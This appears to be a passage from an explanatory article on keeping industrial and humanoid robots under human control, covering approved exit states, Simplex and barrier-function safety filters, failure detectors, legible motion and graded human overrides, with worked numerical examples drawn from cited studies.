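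Losing permission is also different from a fault or a hazard, because the robot may be working perfectly, with nobody near it, and still have no authority to continue. For such cases, Gill-Lakhowal wants engineers to define an approved exit state, a condition in which the robot may leave the task.

Suppose an arm lifts gearbox housings off the cart and sets them on a moving conveyor. A supervisor learns that the batch has a casting defect and withdraws the arm's permission to load the belt. The exits might look like this:

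| Phase | Exit | Problem with halting on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a housing, gripper empty | Stop | None |
| Closing the gripper, housing still on the cart | Open the gripper and back away | Anyone who moves the cart pulls on the arm |
| Lifting the housing off the cart | Lower it onto the cart again | The housing hangs from the gripper and may slip |
| Swinging across to the belt | Carry it to a set-down table | The housing hangs over a walkway |
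| Holding the housing above the belt | Rise, then carry it to the table | The housing could fall onto the moving belt |
| Housing touching the belt, gripper closed | Let go, rise and flag the housing for removal | The belt drags the housing against the gripper |
| Rising from the belt, gripper empty | Finish rising, then stop | The next housing hits the gripper |

In the sixth phase, the safest exit is to finish the action the supervisor has just forbidden. The arm puts the defective housing on the belt, and someone further down has to take it off. Gill-Lakhowal wants a record of who approved each exit because, without one, an engineer who reads the log afterwards can't tell whether the exit was approved or the arm failed to follow the order.

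These exits apply only when nobody is close. If a worker walks up while the arm is swinging across, the arm could hit her on its way to the set-down table, so it should stop and keep its grip. An emergency stop overrides all of these exits. It should also halt the belt, or pressing it in the sixth phase would cause the damage that phase's exit avoids.

Some exits may already exist. Gill-Lakhowal points to PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes such as mixing chemicals. Valves and other parts often have a fail position that they move to when they lose power. But he advises engineers to check how much these cover. A general "stop" command might suit the first phase in the table but be wrong for the sixth.

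The delay before a withdrawal reaches the motors also matters. Suppose the seven phases take 14 seconds in total, each lasts at least half a second, and the supervisor's command takes half a second to arrive. In a quarter of cases, the arm will have moved to another phase before the command arrives. The arm's controller therefore has to choose the exit instead of the supervisor, based on the phase the arm is in when the command arrives.

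To test the plan, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved exit. Short phases need many of these tests. If the housing touches the belt for half a second in each cycle, only one withdrawal in 28 will fall in that phase, and it takes 83 withdrawals for a 95% chance of testing the phase at least once. It would help for engineers to aim some tests at the short phases.

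### More responses, more ways to choose wrongly

A robot whose only response is to stop can fail in two ways, by not stopping or by stopping when it shouldn't. Giving it five responses adds a third, choosing the wrong one. It may step aside into the path of a second worker, or sit down in front of a forklift. If engineers identify 20 situations, they must judge 100 pairings of situation and response, and also consider what happens when the situation changes during a response.

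A robot can also choose the wrong response because it misperceives the scene, even if its rules are correct. The research group Cognizant AI Lab encountered this problem with a planner that predicts the result of each possible action and removes those that a set of encoded laws forbids. What the laws permit can depend on what has happened before. Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) reports substantially better compliance in simulation, but lists a mismatch between the robot's perception and reality as one of two major unsolved problems.

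A response fitted to the situation can also be harder for workers to predict. A worker who walks towards a cart that always stops knows what will happen, but Digit 5 may step aside, stand still or drop to its knees, and she may not know which until it moves. What she learns about the robot may also go out of date. Automation World's *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust* warns that a software update can change how a machine behaves after it has passed a safety assessment. An update that made Digit 5 sit down where it used to step aside might well be an improvement, but it would surprise everyone who was used to the old response.

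Defenders of graded responses can reply that the robot can follow a short, fixed list published by its maker instead of improvising. One mobile robot's manual on ManualsLib contains such a list. If an obstacle enters the robot's path, the robot stops and waits for at least two seconds. If the obstacle is still there and there is enough room, the robot tries to steer round it. If it can't, it looks for another route, and if it finds none, it waits for a human. A worker can learn this sequence in a few minutes. Because the robot always stops first, she has at least two seconds to get out of the way before it moves again.

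A list of graded responses limits the harm from a wrong choice, provided that the robot moves to a more cautious response whenever the right one is uncertain. For most carts and fixed arms, the more cautious response is to stop, which a safety controller can enforce. Graded responses then add few new dangers, as long as nothing in the upper control layers can delay or cancel the stop.

The reply works less well for humanoids, which need graded responses most. It isn't obvious which of Digit 5's responses is the most cautious. Standing still leaves a heavy machine balancing next to a person, sitting down takes time and floor space, and cutting the power may make the robot fall on the person. A rule to do the safest thing when in doubt therefore doesn't settle what the robot should do. Agility's engineers have to rank the responses for each situation, and the robot has to recognise which situation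 it is in.

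## The case for limiting what the robot can do before anyone has to intervene

Many control theorists, who study the mathematics of steering machines, would rather keep a robot out of dangerous situations than decide whether it should stop, kneel or step aside once it is in one. They add a small second part that checks each command and blocks or changes any that would take the robot outside a set of safe states. Like functional-safety engineers, they don't try to verify the main controller. If the second part works, people seldom need to interrupt the robot.

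Fighter jets already carry a system that can prevent a crash without human intervention. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, who could only reach him by radio, told him three times to end the dive. At about the third call, the automatic system calculated that the jet was about to crash, rolled its wings level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

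The same arrangement works whether a person, ordinary software or a neural network steers the machine, because the second part uses only the machine's state and the proposed command.

### A trusted controller in reserve

One of the oldest versions of this approach is the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s. A capable controller does the work, a trusted controller only keeps the machine safe, and a decision module switches between them many times a second. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the trusted controller and the decision module in advance, so the machine stays under control even if the capable controller has bugs.

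If a learned controller steers the warehouse cart and the trusted controller can only brake, the decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while braking can still keep the cart safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the machine safe from that point on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but is not in a recoverable state.

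At 2 metres per second, a cart that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the cart travels 20 cm between checks. The module must therefore switch to the brakes when the free distance is still 1.2 metres.

The trusted controller is far simpler than the main controller it replaces because it doesn't have to deliver the gearbox housings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the trusted controller also helps with software updates, because engineers needn't repeat the safety check after every change to the main controller. They add that it should supplement confidence in the main controller rather than substitute for that confidence.

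After a switch, someone or something has to decide when the capable controller may drive again. In the traditional design, that controller never regains control, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). On a cart, that would mean a manual restart after every close approach. If the module instead hands back control as soon as the cart is safe, the learned controller may accelerate straight back to the limit, making the cart lurch between throttle and brakes (chatter). One remedy is to brake at 1.2 metres but hand back control only when the free distance exceeds, say, 2 metres.

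A simple trusted controller is hard to find for a balancing robot, which can't just brake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way round this. The system checks each backup plan while the machine is running, so the backup controller itself doesn't need to be verified. It accepts a new command only if a safe plan exists for what follows. If the backup controller fails to produce a new safe plan, the machine carries out the last one that passed.

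Each plan still has to end in a state the machine can hold indefinitely. A cart can stand still, and an aeroplane can circle. A humanoid might kneel, provided the floor in front of it stays clear until it gets there.

### Changing a command as little as possible

When a small change to a command is enough to keep the robot safe, a safety filter makes that change instead of replacing the whole command, as Simplex does. Safety filters usually rely on a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed. Engineers choose h so that it is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0.

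For a cart approaching a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is the distance left over after braking:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the free distance, v the speed and a the braking rate. With 1 metre of free distance and 2 m/s² of braking, h stays at or above zero up to 2 metres per second. If the learned controller requests 2.5, the filter trims the request to 2, because a cart moving at 2.5 metres per second would need 1.56 metres to stop. The limit falls as the cart gets closer, to 1.4 metres per second at 50 cm and 1 metre per second at 25 cm. (The full separation-distance formula also allows for reaction time and for the person's own movement.)

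A filter that acted only at the limit would brake hard every time. Control theorists therefore restrict how fast the robot may use up its margin:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the margin can shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition never leaves it.

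Many commands usually satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one nearest to the command that the main controller wanted, u_des:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and to what the motors and brakes can do

Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s with 1 metre free, which gives h = 0.75 metres. The learned controller commands an acceleration of 1.5 m/s². For this cart, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), where u is the acceleration. If α(h) is 2h, with time in seconds, the margin may shrink by at most 1.5 metres per second, so the filter allows an acceleration of 1 m/s². If α(h) is h, the cart has to slow down at 0.5 m/s². Both settings are safe, but the first lets the cart work faster and makes it brake later and harder.

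Suppose the sensor overestimates the free distance by 30 cm, reporting 1.3 metres when the obstacle is 1 metre away. The filter calculates correctly from that reading, permitting 2.3 metres per second and then slowing the cart to stop after 1.3 metres. The cart therefore hits the obstacle at 1.1 metres per second.

With this error, stronger brakes make the cart hit the obstacle faster, because the filter allows a higher approach speed. The impact speed is the square root of 2ae, where a is the braking deceleration and e is the error, however far away the obstacle was. With brakes twice as strong, the cart hits at 1.5 metres per second. Engineers can subtract 30 cm from every reading, but then the cart will stop 30 cm short of a loading dock whenever the reading is right.

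### What filters do to learned controllers

A cart on a straight aisle can only go faster or slower, but a robot arm can also move sideways, so a filter that substitutes the nearest permitted command may push it off its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) found in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that this can badly disrupt a learned controller. Such a controller imitates demonstrations, and the filter can push the arm into positions that none of them included.

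Their own filter keeps the arm on the learned controller's intended path and changes only its speed. Before each short movement, the filter calculates all the space the arm could occupy while it moves and then stops, and all the space a person could reach in the same time. If the two overlap, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. For tasks that involve contact, the arm may keep moving if any impact would be too weak to hurt. They also trained the controller without any information about speed, so that being slowed down would not be unfamiliar to it.

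The researchers tested real robot arms on three tasks: sorting blocks while a person reached into the same area, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They counted a state as unsafe if a person moving as fast as the model allows could have come into contact with an arm that had too much energy, which is a much stricter standard than counting actual collisions. Without the filter, the arms completed 79% of runs on average but were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and no run was safe throughout. With the filter, they completed 80% and were never in an unsafe state.

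In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a filter based on a control barrier function. The robot succeeded in 43% of runs with that filter and 80% with their own. Each filter had only 30 runs, but the gap is too large to be chance. But because their own filter never lets the arm leave its path, the arm will wait indefinitely behind a toolbox left in the way.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, did get a barrier function to work with a learned controller, and theirs can steer around the toolbox. They build h from a map of the occupied space and apply it to points all over the arm and on whatever the gripper is holding. The arm then follows the learned controller's planned trajectory as closely as the filter allows. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles, in 1,600 runs per method:

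| | Finished the task | Avoided collisions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier filter, gripper only | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues' filter | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

Filtering raised success overall because collisions often ruined the unfiltered runs. But success fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in the tasks that varied the object to be picked up, partly because the learned controller kept trying to grasp objects that the filter blocked it from touching. The choice between the two filters depends on the workplace. With the gripper-only filter, the robot finished more tasks but collided in three times as many runs.

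Even the better filter left a collision in about one run in eleven, although the simulator gave it noiseless perception. Some obstacles were never in view, and some objects slipped in the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues count a few of the collisions as artefacts of the simulator. They also ran the filter on a real arm that was putting a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm finished twice without a collision, which shows that the method can run fast enough on real hardware but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

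A filter can also correct a human operator's commands. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled a humanoid's arms at two neighbouring safety switches. The filter kept the robot's tool at least 5 cm from the wrong switch. If the operator kept pushing towards it, the arm returned to its starting pose and waited for recalibration and a new command. The operator completed 10 of 12 attempts and never touched the wrong switch, but with so few attempts, the true rate of wrong contacts could be as high as 22%. In a separate simulation, all nine attempts with the filter ended safely, compared with five of nine without it.

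### Detecting that the robot is out of its depth

A barrier function can keep an arm from hitting a worker, but it doesn't prevent the arm from packing the wrong part. Researchers add a failure detector to catch such errors. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that continually scores how likely the current attempt is to fail. It learns from recorded attempts labelled as successes or failures.

Engineers then have to decide how high a score should stop the robot. Many researchers use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from past results without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these. If the next successful run resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding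 the threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026) varies the threshold during the task because scores rise and fall during normal work.

A 5% false-alarm rate is still a lot in a factory. An arm that makes 60 picks an hour would stop needlessly three times an hour, and a person supervising 20 such arms would get a false alarm every minute on average. Combining detectors can raise the rate further. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high, which should catch more failures, but two detectors with a 5% false-alarm rate each can have a combined rate of up to 10%.

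The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To be useful, an alarm must also come before the arm drops the casting. According to *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), existing conformal methods don't guarantee few false alarms and timely detection together.

More seriously, the guarantee depends on tomorrow's runs resembling the recorded ones. If the warehouse changes supplier and the new housings are shinier, the 5% figure may no longer hold, just when the learned controller is most likely to make mistakes. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more reliable under such changes by altering the data that engineers use to train and calibrate them.

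A robot that can ask for help doesn't have to abandon the task. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to estimate how much the robot's next action differs from an expert's. If the estimate is above a threshold, the expert supplies the action instead. The researchers choose the threshold by counting how many test tasks fail at each candidate value.

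Suppose a company will accept a failure rate of up to 10%, tests ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, and wants no more than a 5% chance of approving any threshold with a higher failure rate. The method then approves a threshold only if at most two of its 100 tasks fail. This limit is much stricter than 10% because, with ten thresholds tested, a bad one may do well by luck.

In simulation, the method raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of controller without expert help, and met the chosen target in most settings. The target covers failed tasks, not injuries. A real expert may take several seconds to answer, so the robot needs a safe way to wait in each phase of its task, as it does when someone withdraws its permission.

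A robot that asks for help too often wears out the people who answer. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes some of the excess requests to poorly calibrated scores, which make the robot treat too many outcomes as possible, and reports fewer requests after better calibration. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains the robot to ask only when help is likely to improve the outcome, based on its recent progress and the results of earlier requests. A robot stuck behind a pallet should ask the person who can move it, but if nobody nearby can, the request only interrupts people.

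### The conditions behind the guarantee

The mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the robot and the room, so it can fail when the model is wrong. If a wet floor halves the braking, the cart that the filter allowed to approach at 2 metres per second hits the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second, even with perfect sensors. Engineers can include such uncertainty in the model, but this shrinks the safe set and slows the robot.

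Someone also has to define the safe set, and the definition can omit an important hazard. An arm can stay clear of every object in the room while it carries a hot casting over a worker's head. Any robot that handles objects also needs exceptions, because it has to touch some of them. Wilkinson and colleagues create an exception by finding the target object in the camera image and removing a box around it from the obstacle map. If a worker reaches for the same object, part of her hand may be inside that box and so be removed from the map too.

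Sometimes no safe command is left. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that in tests of a learned filter, the arm sometimes avoided one obstacle and hit another when the two stood close together. A person can also move towards an arm faster than its motors can move it away. Filters therefore need a separate backup stop that they can't override.

A filter can also override a person at the wrong moment. In an experiment in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), an operator deliberately steered a robot toward trees and the filter overrode him, as intended. But if an arm has pinned a worker against a rack and a colleague tries to move it away manually using the controls, the same kind of filter may block the commands because the arm is too close to a person. The designers of the F-16 system required that the pilot be able to interrupt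 a recovery and switch the system off.

The designers also ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". Pilots, like factory workers, may disable a safeguard that keeps interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that, according to one pilot, a single false recovery would probably be enough. The designers therefore measured when pilots themselves would pull up, and set the system to act later than that. A factory can't copy this directly, because people walk past its robots all day and a filter that waits until the last moment will frighten them even if the robot never touches them.

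Frequent intervention also makes the robot harder to anticipate, because the motion a worker sees combines the outputs of two controllers with different aims. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes an arm that jitters in front of an obstacle without getting past it when the main controller follows a fixed plan. The arm's motion is unpredictable even though the filter bounds its behaviour. Researchers disagree about which designs chatter most. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and expect filters to be smoother, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the drawbacks of filters.

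Keeping the arm on its intended path, as Römer and colleagues do, should help, because a worker who has correctly guessed where the arm is going will still be right. But the arm's speed keeps changing, and people may care more about that. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) found that changes in speed affected people's acceptance of a robot more than its distance from them did. When the arm slows down beside a worker's hand, she can't tell whether the filter is holding it back, the learned controller is waiting for her to finish, or the arm is about to reach for something else.

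## The case for robots that workers can read and correct

If a worker can't tell why a robot arm has slowed down beside her hand, she can't tell whether to correct it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argue that she controls the robot only if she can tell what it is about to do in time to change it. She also needs a way to change what it does without stopping it completely.

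A robot arm might sort returned goods into two adjacent bins, one for resale and one for scrap. If the only override is the emergency stop, most workers would probably let an item fall into the wrong bin and retrieve it later, because resetting and restarting the arm takes longer. If they could redirect the arm with a push, the correction would take only a few seconds.

Factories seldom give workers this kind of influence. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on systems that monitor workers and adapt the work to them, found that workers almost never take part in the decisions that change their tasks. The survey is mostly about scheduling and workload, but a robot that adjusts its motion to a worker without letting her adjust the robot in turn also denies her a say in how her work changes.

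### Two probabilities

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that moving as people expect can conflict with making a robot's intentions clear. Engineers used to assume that the first would also achieve the second. Predictable motion suits an observer who already knows the robot's goal, while legible motion helps an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly.

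Both can be written as probabilities. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. Every path ξ has a cost C, such as its length, and costlier paths are exponentially less likely:

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C[ξ])

This is the probability of the path given the goal G. The most predictable path maximises this probability, so it is a straight line if length is the only cost.

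Legibility depends on the reverse probability, that of the goal given the path so far. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, score a whole movement by averaging this probability over time, with a weight w(t) that shrinks as the movement goes on:

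legibility = ∫ w(t) · P(G | path up to t) dt ÷ ∫ w(t) dt

The early part of the arm's path counts for more because any path makes its goal clear by the end. If a worker learns which bin the arm has chosen only when the item drops, it is too late to correct the choice.

Suppose the centres of the two bins are 20 cm apart, and the gripper starts 60 cm in front of the point midway between them. The arm has chosen the right-hand bin. Beforehand, the worker considers both bins equally likely, and every extra 2 cm of travel makes a path about 2.7 times less likely in her eyes. If she assumes that the gripper will take the shortest route from wherever it is now, the distance already travelled cancels out. Only the remaining distances to the two bins matter:

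P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(d_left − d_right) ÷ 2)), with distances in centimetres

On the direct path, once the gripper has moved 20 cm forward, it is 40.6 cm from the right-hand bin and 42.2 cm from the left-hand one. That difference makes the right-hand bin 69% likely to be the target. If the gripper has also swung 10 cm to the right by then, the distances are 40 cm and 44.7 cm, and the probability rises to 91%.

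| | Direct path | Slight bend | Wide swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the right after 20 cm forward | 3.3 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Probability of the right-hand bin at that point | 69% | 91% | 99% |
| Probability after 40 cm forward | 95% | 98% | over 99% |
| Legibility, counting the earlier probability twice | 78% | 94% | 99% |
| Extra travel | none | 1.5 cm | 8.7 cm |
| Likelihood of the path compared with the direct one | 1 | about 1/2 | about 1/77 |

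Bending the arm's path away from the left-hand bin makes its motion more legible, because an arm aiming for that bin would have no reason to move away from it. But the bend also makes the motion less predictable to someone who already knows the goal and expects the arm to go straight there.

The bend also gives the worker more time to intervene. If the gripper moves at 250 mm per second and she acts once she is 90% sure, the direct path gives her one second before the gripper reaches the bin. The slight bend gives her about 1.6 seconds and makes the whole movement only 0.06 seconds longer.

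People don't find the wide swing better still, although the formula scores it higher. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested exaggerated paths on novices. Exaggeration made the motion more legible up to a limit, beyond which the path became confusing and people's confidence that they knew the robot's intent fell significantly. They therefore restrict the planner to a "trust region" of paths that are not too surprising. The formula goes wrong because it considers only two bins, whereas a worker who sees the gripper swing 10 cm past the right-hand bin may think it is heading for her toolbox.

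The better kind of motion depends on what the worker already knows. If the arm alternates between the bins all day, she knows where it will go next, and a straight path suits her. But if the arm chooses a bin based on what the camera detects in each item, she needs the curved path to show her which one it has chosen. A safety filter can make the path misleading, because an arm that swerves round an obstacle may look as if it is heading for a different bin.

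### What people do with readable motion

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested both kinds of motion in a task that people shared with a physical robot. The results suggested that these motions improved task performance, made the collaboration more fluent, and raised ratings of qualities such as trust or comfort.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on when people step in. Sixty people each supervised an arm through 64 trials of placing coloured shapes in matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the rest. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading; when misleading, it headed first for holes it wasn't going to use. Participants could take hold of the arm at any point and guide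 it. They believed it was learning from them and that its successes would earn them money.

People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent arm and were more likely to correct the competent one unnecessarily. The researchers had expected them to trust the competent arm too much and miss its mistakes. People were also more sensitive to the competent arm's errors when the motion was legible or predictable.

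Fatigue may explain part of this, since the incompetent arm needed correcting in 48 of the 64 trials and the competent one in 16. More precise corrections also took more physical effort. Whatever the cause, knowing where the arm is going doesn't guarantee that a worker will intervene. The participants all came from a university community, and each combination of competence and motion had only ten of them, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects of legibility.

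People can also see from legible motion when they can stop steering. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while software infers the goal and assists. When the arm's motion is ambiguous, users keep steering unnecessarily if the inferred goal is right, and notice late if it is wrong.

At every moment, the controller compares how likely a movement would be if the arm were heading for the inferred goal or for the goal most easily confused with it. It then picks a movement that makes progress toward the inferred goal and distinguishes it from the other. Earlier methods planned whole paths in advance, which doesn't work when a person may change direction at any time. In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real arm, users better understood which goal the software had inferred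 and spent less effort on control than with ordinary assistance.

Results from different laboratories are hard to combine because researchers measure legibility differently. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, studied a robot arm that helped an operator mix chemicals. Operators compared pairs of movements and chose the one they trusted more. A machine-learning model predicted these choices with 84% accuracy from how the person and the robot had moved. The researchers gave less sharply curved paths higher legibility scores. On that scale, the direct path to the bin would score higher than the slight bend, the reverse of the result in the table. They also inferred predictability from the smoothness of the motion, which leaves out what the observer expects.

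Lights, displays and speech can convey information that a robot's motion can't. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that these signals should complement clear motion, not make up for motion that people can't follow. In *ReachVox* (2025), people in virtual reality worked with a robot arm with and without a display marking the places it could reach. With the display, they gave higher ratings for safe cooperation and overall trust, but their ratings of the arm's motion did not differ significantly. Six participants found the task easier and faster with the display. These are opinions from a virtual workplace, so they are weak evidence that such a display would prevent errors or unnecessary stops in a real one.

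*Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (Kavousian, Tesic and colleagues, RWTH Aachen University, 2026) proposes showing the worker the planned path in an augmented-reality headset before the arm moves. The worker describes the task in words and gestures, answers the software's questions about anything unclear, then checks and edits the result. This would let her correct the sorting arm before it reached for anything. The researchers have not yet built a demonstrator. Their design also lets the arm repeat an approved program without constant supervision, so a worker who arrives later may never have seen the preview.

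### A ladder of overrides

Once the worker can tell that the arm has chosen the wrong bin, she needs a suitable way to intervene. The options run from asking it to slow down to pressing the emergency stop. For each one, designers have to decide what the robot must preserve in order to resume and who has authority in the meantime. For the sorting arm, a sensible set of rules might be:

| Override | What the robot must preserve | Who has authority |
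|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Goal and path | The worker sets the speed, the robot steers |
| Pause | Goal, current step and grip on the item | The worker, until she tells it to resume |
| Hand guiding | The task and what it is holding, but not the old path | The worker, until she lets go |
| Spoken correction | A record of finished steps, but not the rest of the plan | The worker chooses the goal, the robot steers |
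| Remote takeover | The task, plus a record of what the operator changed | The remote operator, until both sides confirm the return |
| Emergency stop | Nothing that the stop itself depends on | Nobody can move it until a person resets and restarts it |

Slowing down is the easiest to undo, since only the timing changes. After a pause, the robot has to check the scene again, because somebody may have moved a bin. A person should also give the order to resume. In OSHA's case of the cleaned reflector, a sensor triggered the restart while a man was within reach.

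Hand guiding requires a rule for what happens when the worker lets go. The arm that Wang and colleagues used yielded to a push, then planned a new path from its current position to the nearest target. That rule is easy to learn but works badly for adjacent bins. If the gripper is over the left-hand bin and the worker pushes it 8 cm towards the right-hand one, the left-hand bin is still nearer, so the arm goes back to it. The worker may also have pushed the arm only to reach something underneath, without wanting to change its target. Legible motion helps again here, because the arm's first few centimetres of movement after she lets go show her which target the software has selected.

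A worker can change the robot's goal with a spoken correction, without touching the robot. In *ExpressMM* (2026), a language model plans the actions of a mobile robot, and when the user gives a new instruction, a new plan replaces the remaining steps. If the sorting arm is already holding the item when the worker says "that one's scrap", the new plan has to start with the item in the gripper. Otherwise, the arm would try to pick up something it already has.

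Authority is hardest to settle during remote takeover, because the operator and the software may both be steering. Liu, Li and colleagues use a formula to divide control between them. The operator's share starts at a baseline and falls towards a minimum as the software becomes more confident about the goal and the arm gets closer to it. With a baseline of 80% and a minimum of 20%, the operator keeps 80% of control when the software's confidence is 60% or lower. At 90% confidence, with the remaining distance equal to 30% of the workspace, her share is about 48%.

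If she releases the joystick, the software takes over completely. That makes sense for someone who tires easily and wants the arm to finish feeding her. On a factory robot, it would do the opposite of an enabling switch, which stops the robot when the programmer lets go. It could also be dangerous over a radio link. If the software treats missing commands as a released joystick, a lost connection would start autonomous motion while the operator thinks she is in control. A factory version should stop when the signal is lost and let the software take over only after the operator confirms the handover.

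The emergency stop must work even if the robot has lost its record of the task. A log of the last completed step can speed up the restart, but the arm may have dropped the item or left its path while braking, so someone has to check the arm and the item before relying on the log.

### A learned controller that can be interrupted

Many learned controllers take a single instruction at the start, and others accept a new one only after finishing the current step. In *VITA-E*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a controller that a person can interrupt mid-action, and tested it on a humanoid from the Chinese company Fourier. The controller runs two copies of the same model. The active copy performs the task while the standby copy processes whatever the person says next. If the person asks a question, the standby copy answers while the arm keeps moving. If the person gives a new task or tells the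 robot to stop, the standby copy halts the active one.

The researchers taught the model to handle interruptions by inserting a command such as "Stop!" at random points in recorded movements and training it to respond by sending the robot a halt command. In a test, the original model never stopped the robot correctly, and the trained one always did. However, the trained model was only 60% accurate at recognising that a task was finished.

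On the robot, the spoken stop command worked in all 30 trials, as did interrupting the robot's speech. Switching to a new task worked in 28 of 30. A command with a true failure rate of almost 10% could still succeed in all 30 trials. The researchers measured an average delay of 2.26 seconds for spoken answers but did not report how long the robot took to stop moving after hearing "stop", which a worker beside the arm would need to know.

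This "emergency stop" is really a spoken pause. It works only if the software detects the command, the model interprets it correctly and the halt message reaches the robot. Because it depends on much of the software that the person may be trying to stop, the robot still needs a red emergency stop button. The spoken command would be useful mainly for everyday corrections, when nobody is in danger and the worker's hands are full.

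Before starting a new task, VITA-E moves the arm back to its initial pose by reversing its stored movements. This is slow, and the researchers hope to find smoother transitions, but anyone who saw the arm reach out can predict its route back. Someone may have put a hand into the space the arm has just left, so the return needs the same protection as any other movement.

In the two failed switches, the model treated the new order as conversation, so it gave a spoken reply and carried on with the old task. A worker who hears a quick reply will probably assume that the robot has obeyed.

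### Clear signals can earn too much trust

Critics of readable robots worry that people will watch a robot less closely if it moves clearly and answers politely, because it may seem more competent than it is. Legible motion shows which bin the arm has chosen, but not whether the choice is correct or whether the cameras have detected the worker's hand.

A pilot experiment gives some support to this worry. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a small social robot. The robot offered some people encouragement and help when they seemed frustrated, and mostly gave others plain answers to questions. People trusted the encouraging version more, although there was no reliable difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. This difference in trust shrank when spoken communication broke down. The sample was small, the assignment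 to groups was not fully random, and the task lacked the physical danger of working with an industrial robot. But the result shows that a robot's manner can raise trust without a matching gain in performance. Finding out whether workers then take more risks would require accident records and experiments on over-trust.

Defenders of readable robots reply that the signals should show uncertainty as well as intent. The controller that Liu, Li and colleagues designed does this through the feel of the joystick. The arm moves assertively towards a goal only when the software's confidence is high, and otherwise leaves more of the steering to the user. Pagliarani and colleagues add that a robot should become more predictable as its uncertainty grows, and should give way or ask for clarification if its motion can't make the situation clear. Hesitation alone isn't enough, because it could mean anything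 from caution to failure.

This reply works only if the software's confidence is justified. The sorting arm's software might allow for only two goals, the resale bin and the scrap bin. If the worker wants an item on the table for inspection, neither goal is right, but the two probabilities still add up to 100%. The software may become 95% confident in one bin, and the arm will then move towards it in its clearest and most assertive way. Including "none of these" among the possible goals would help.

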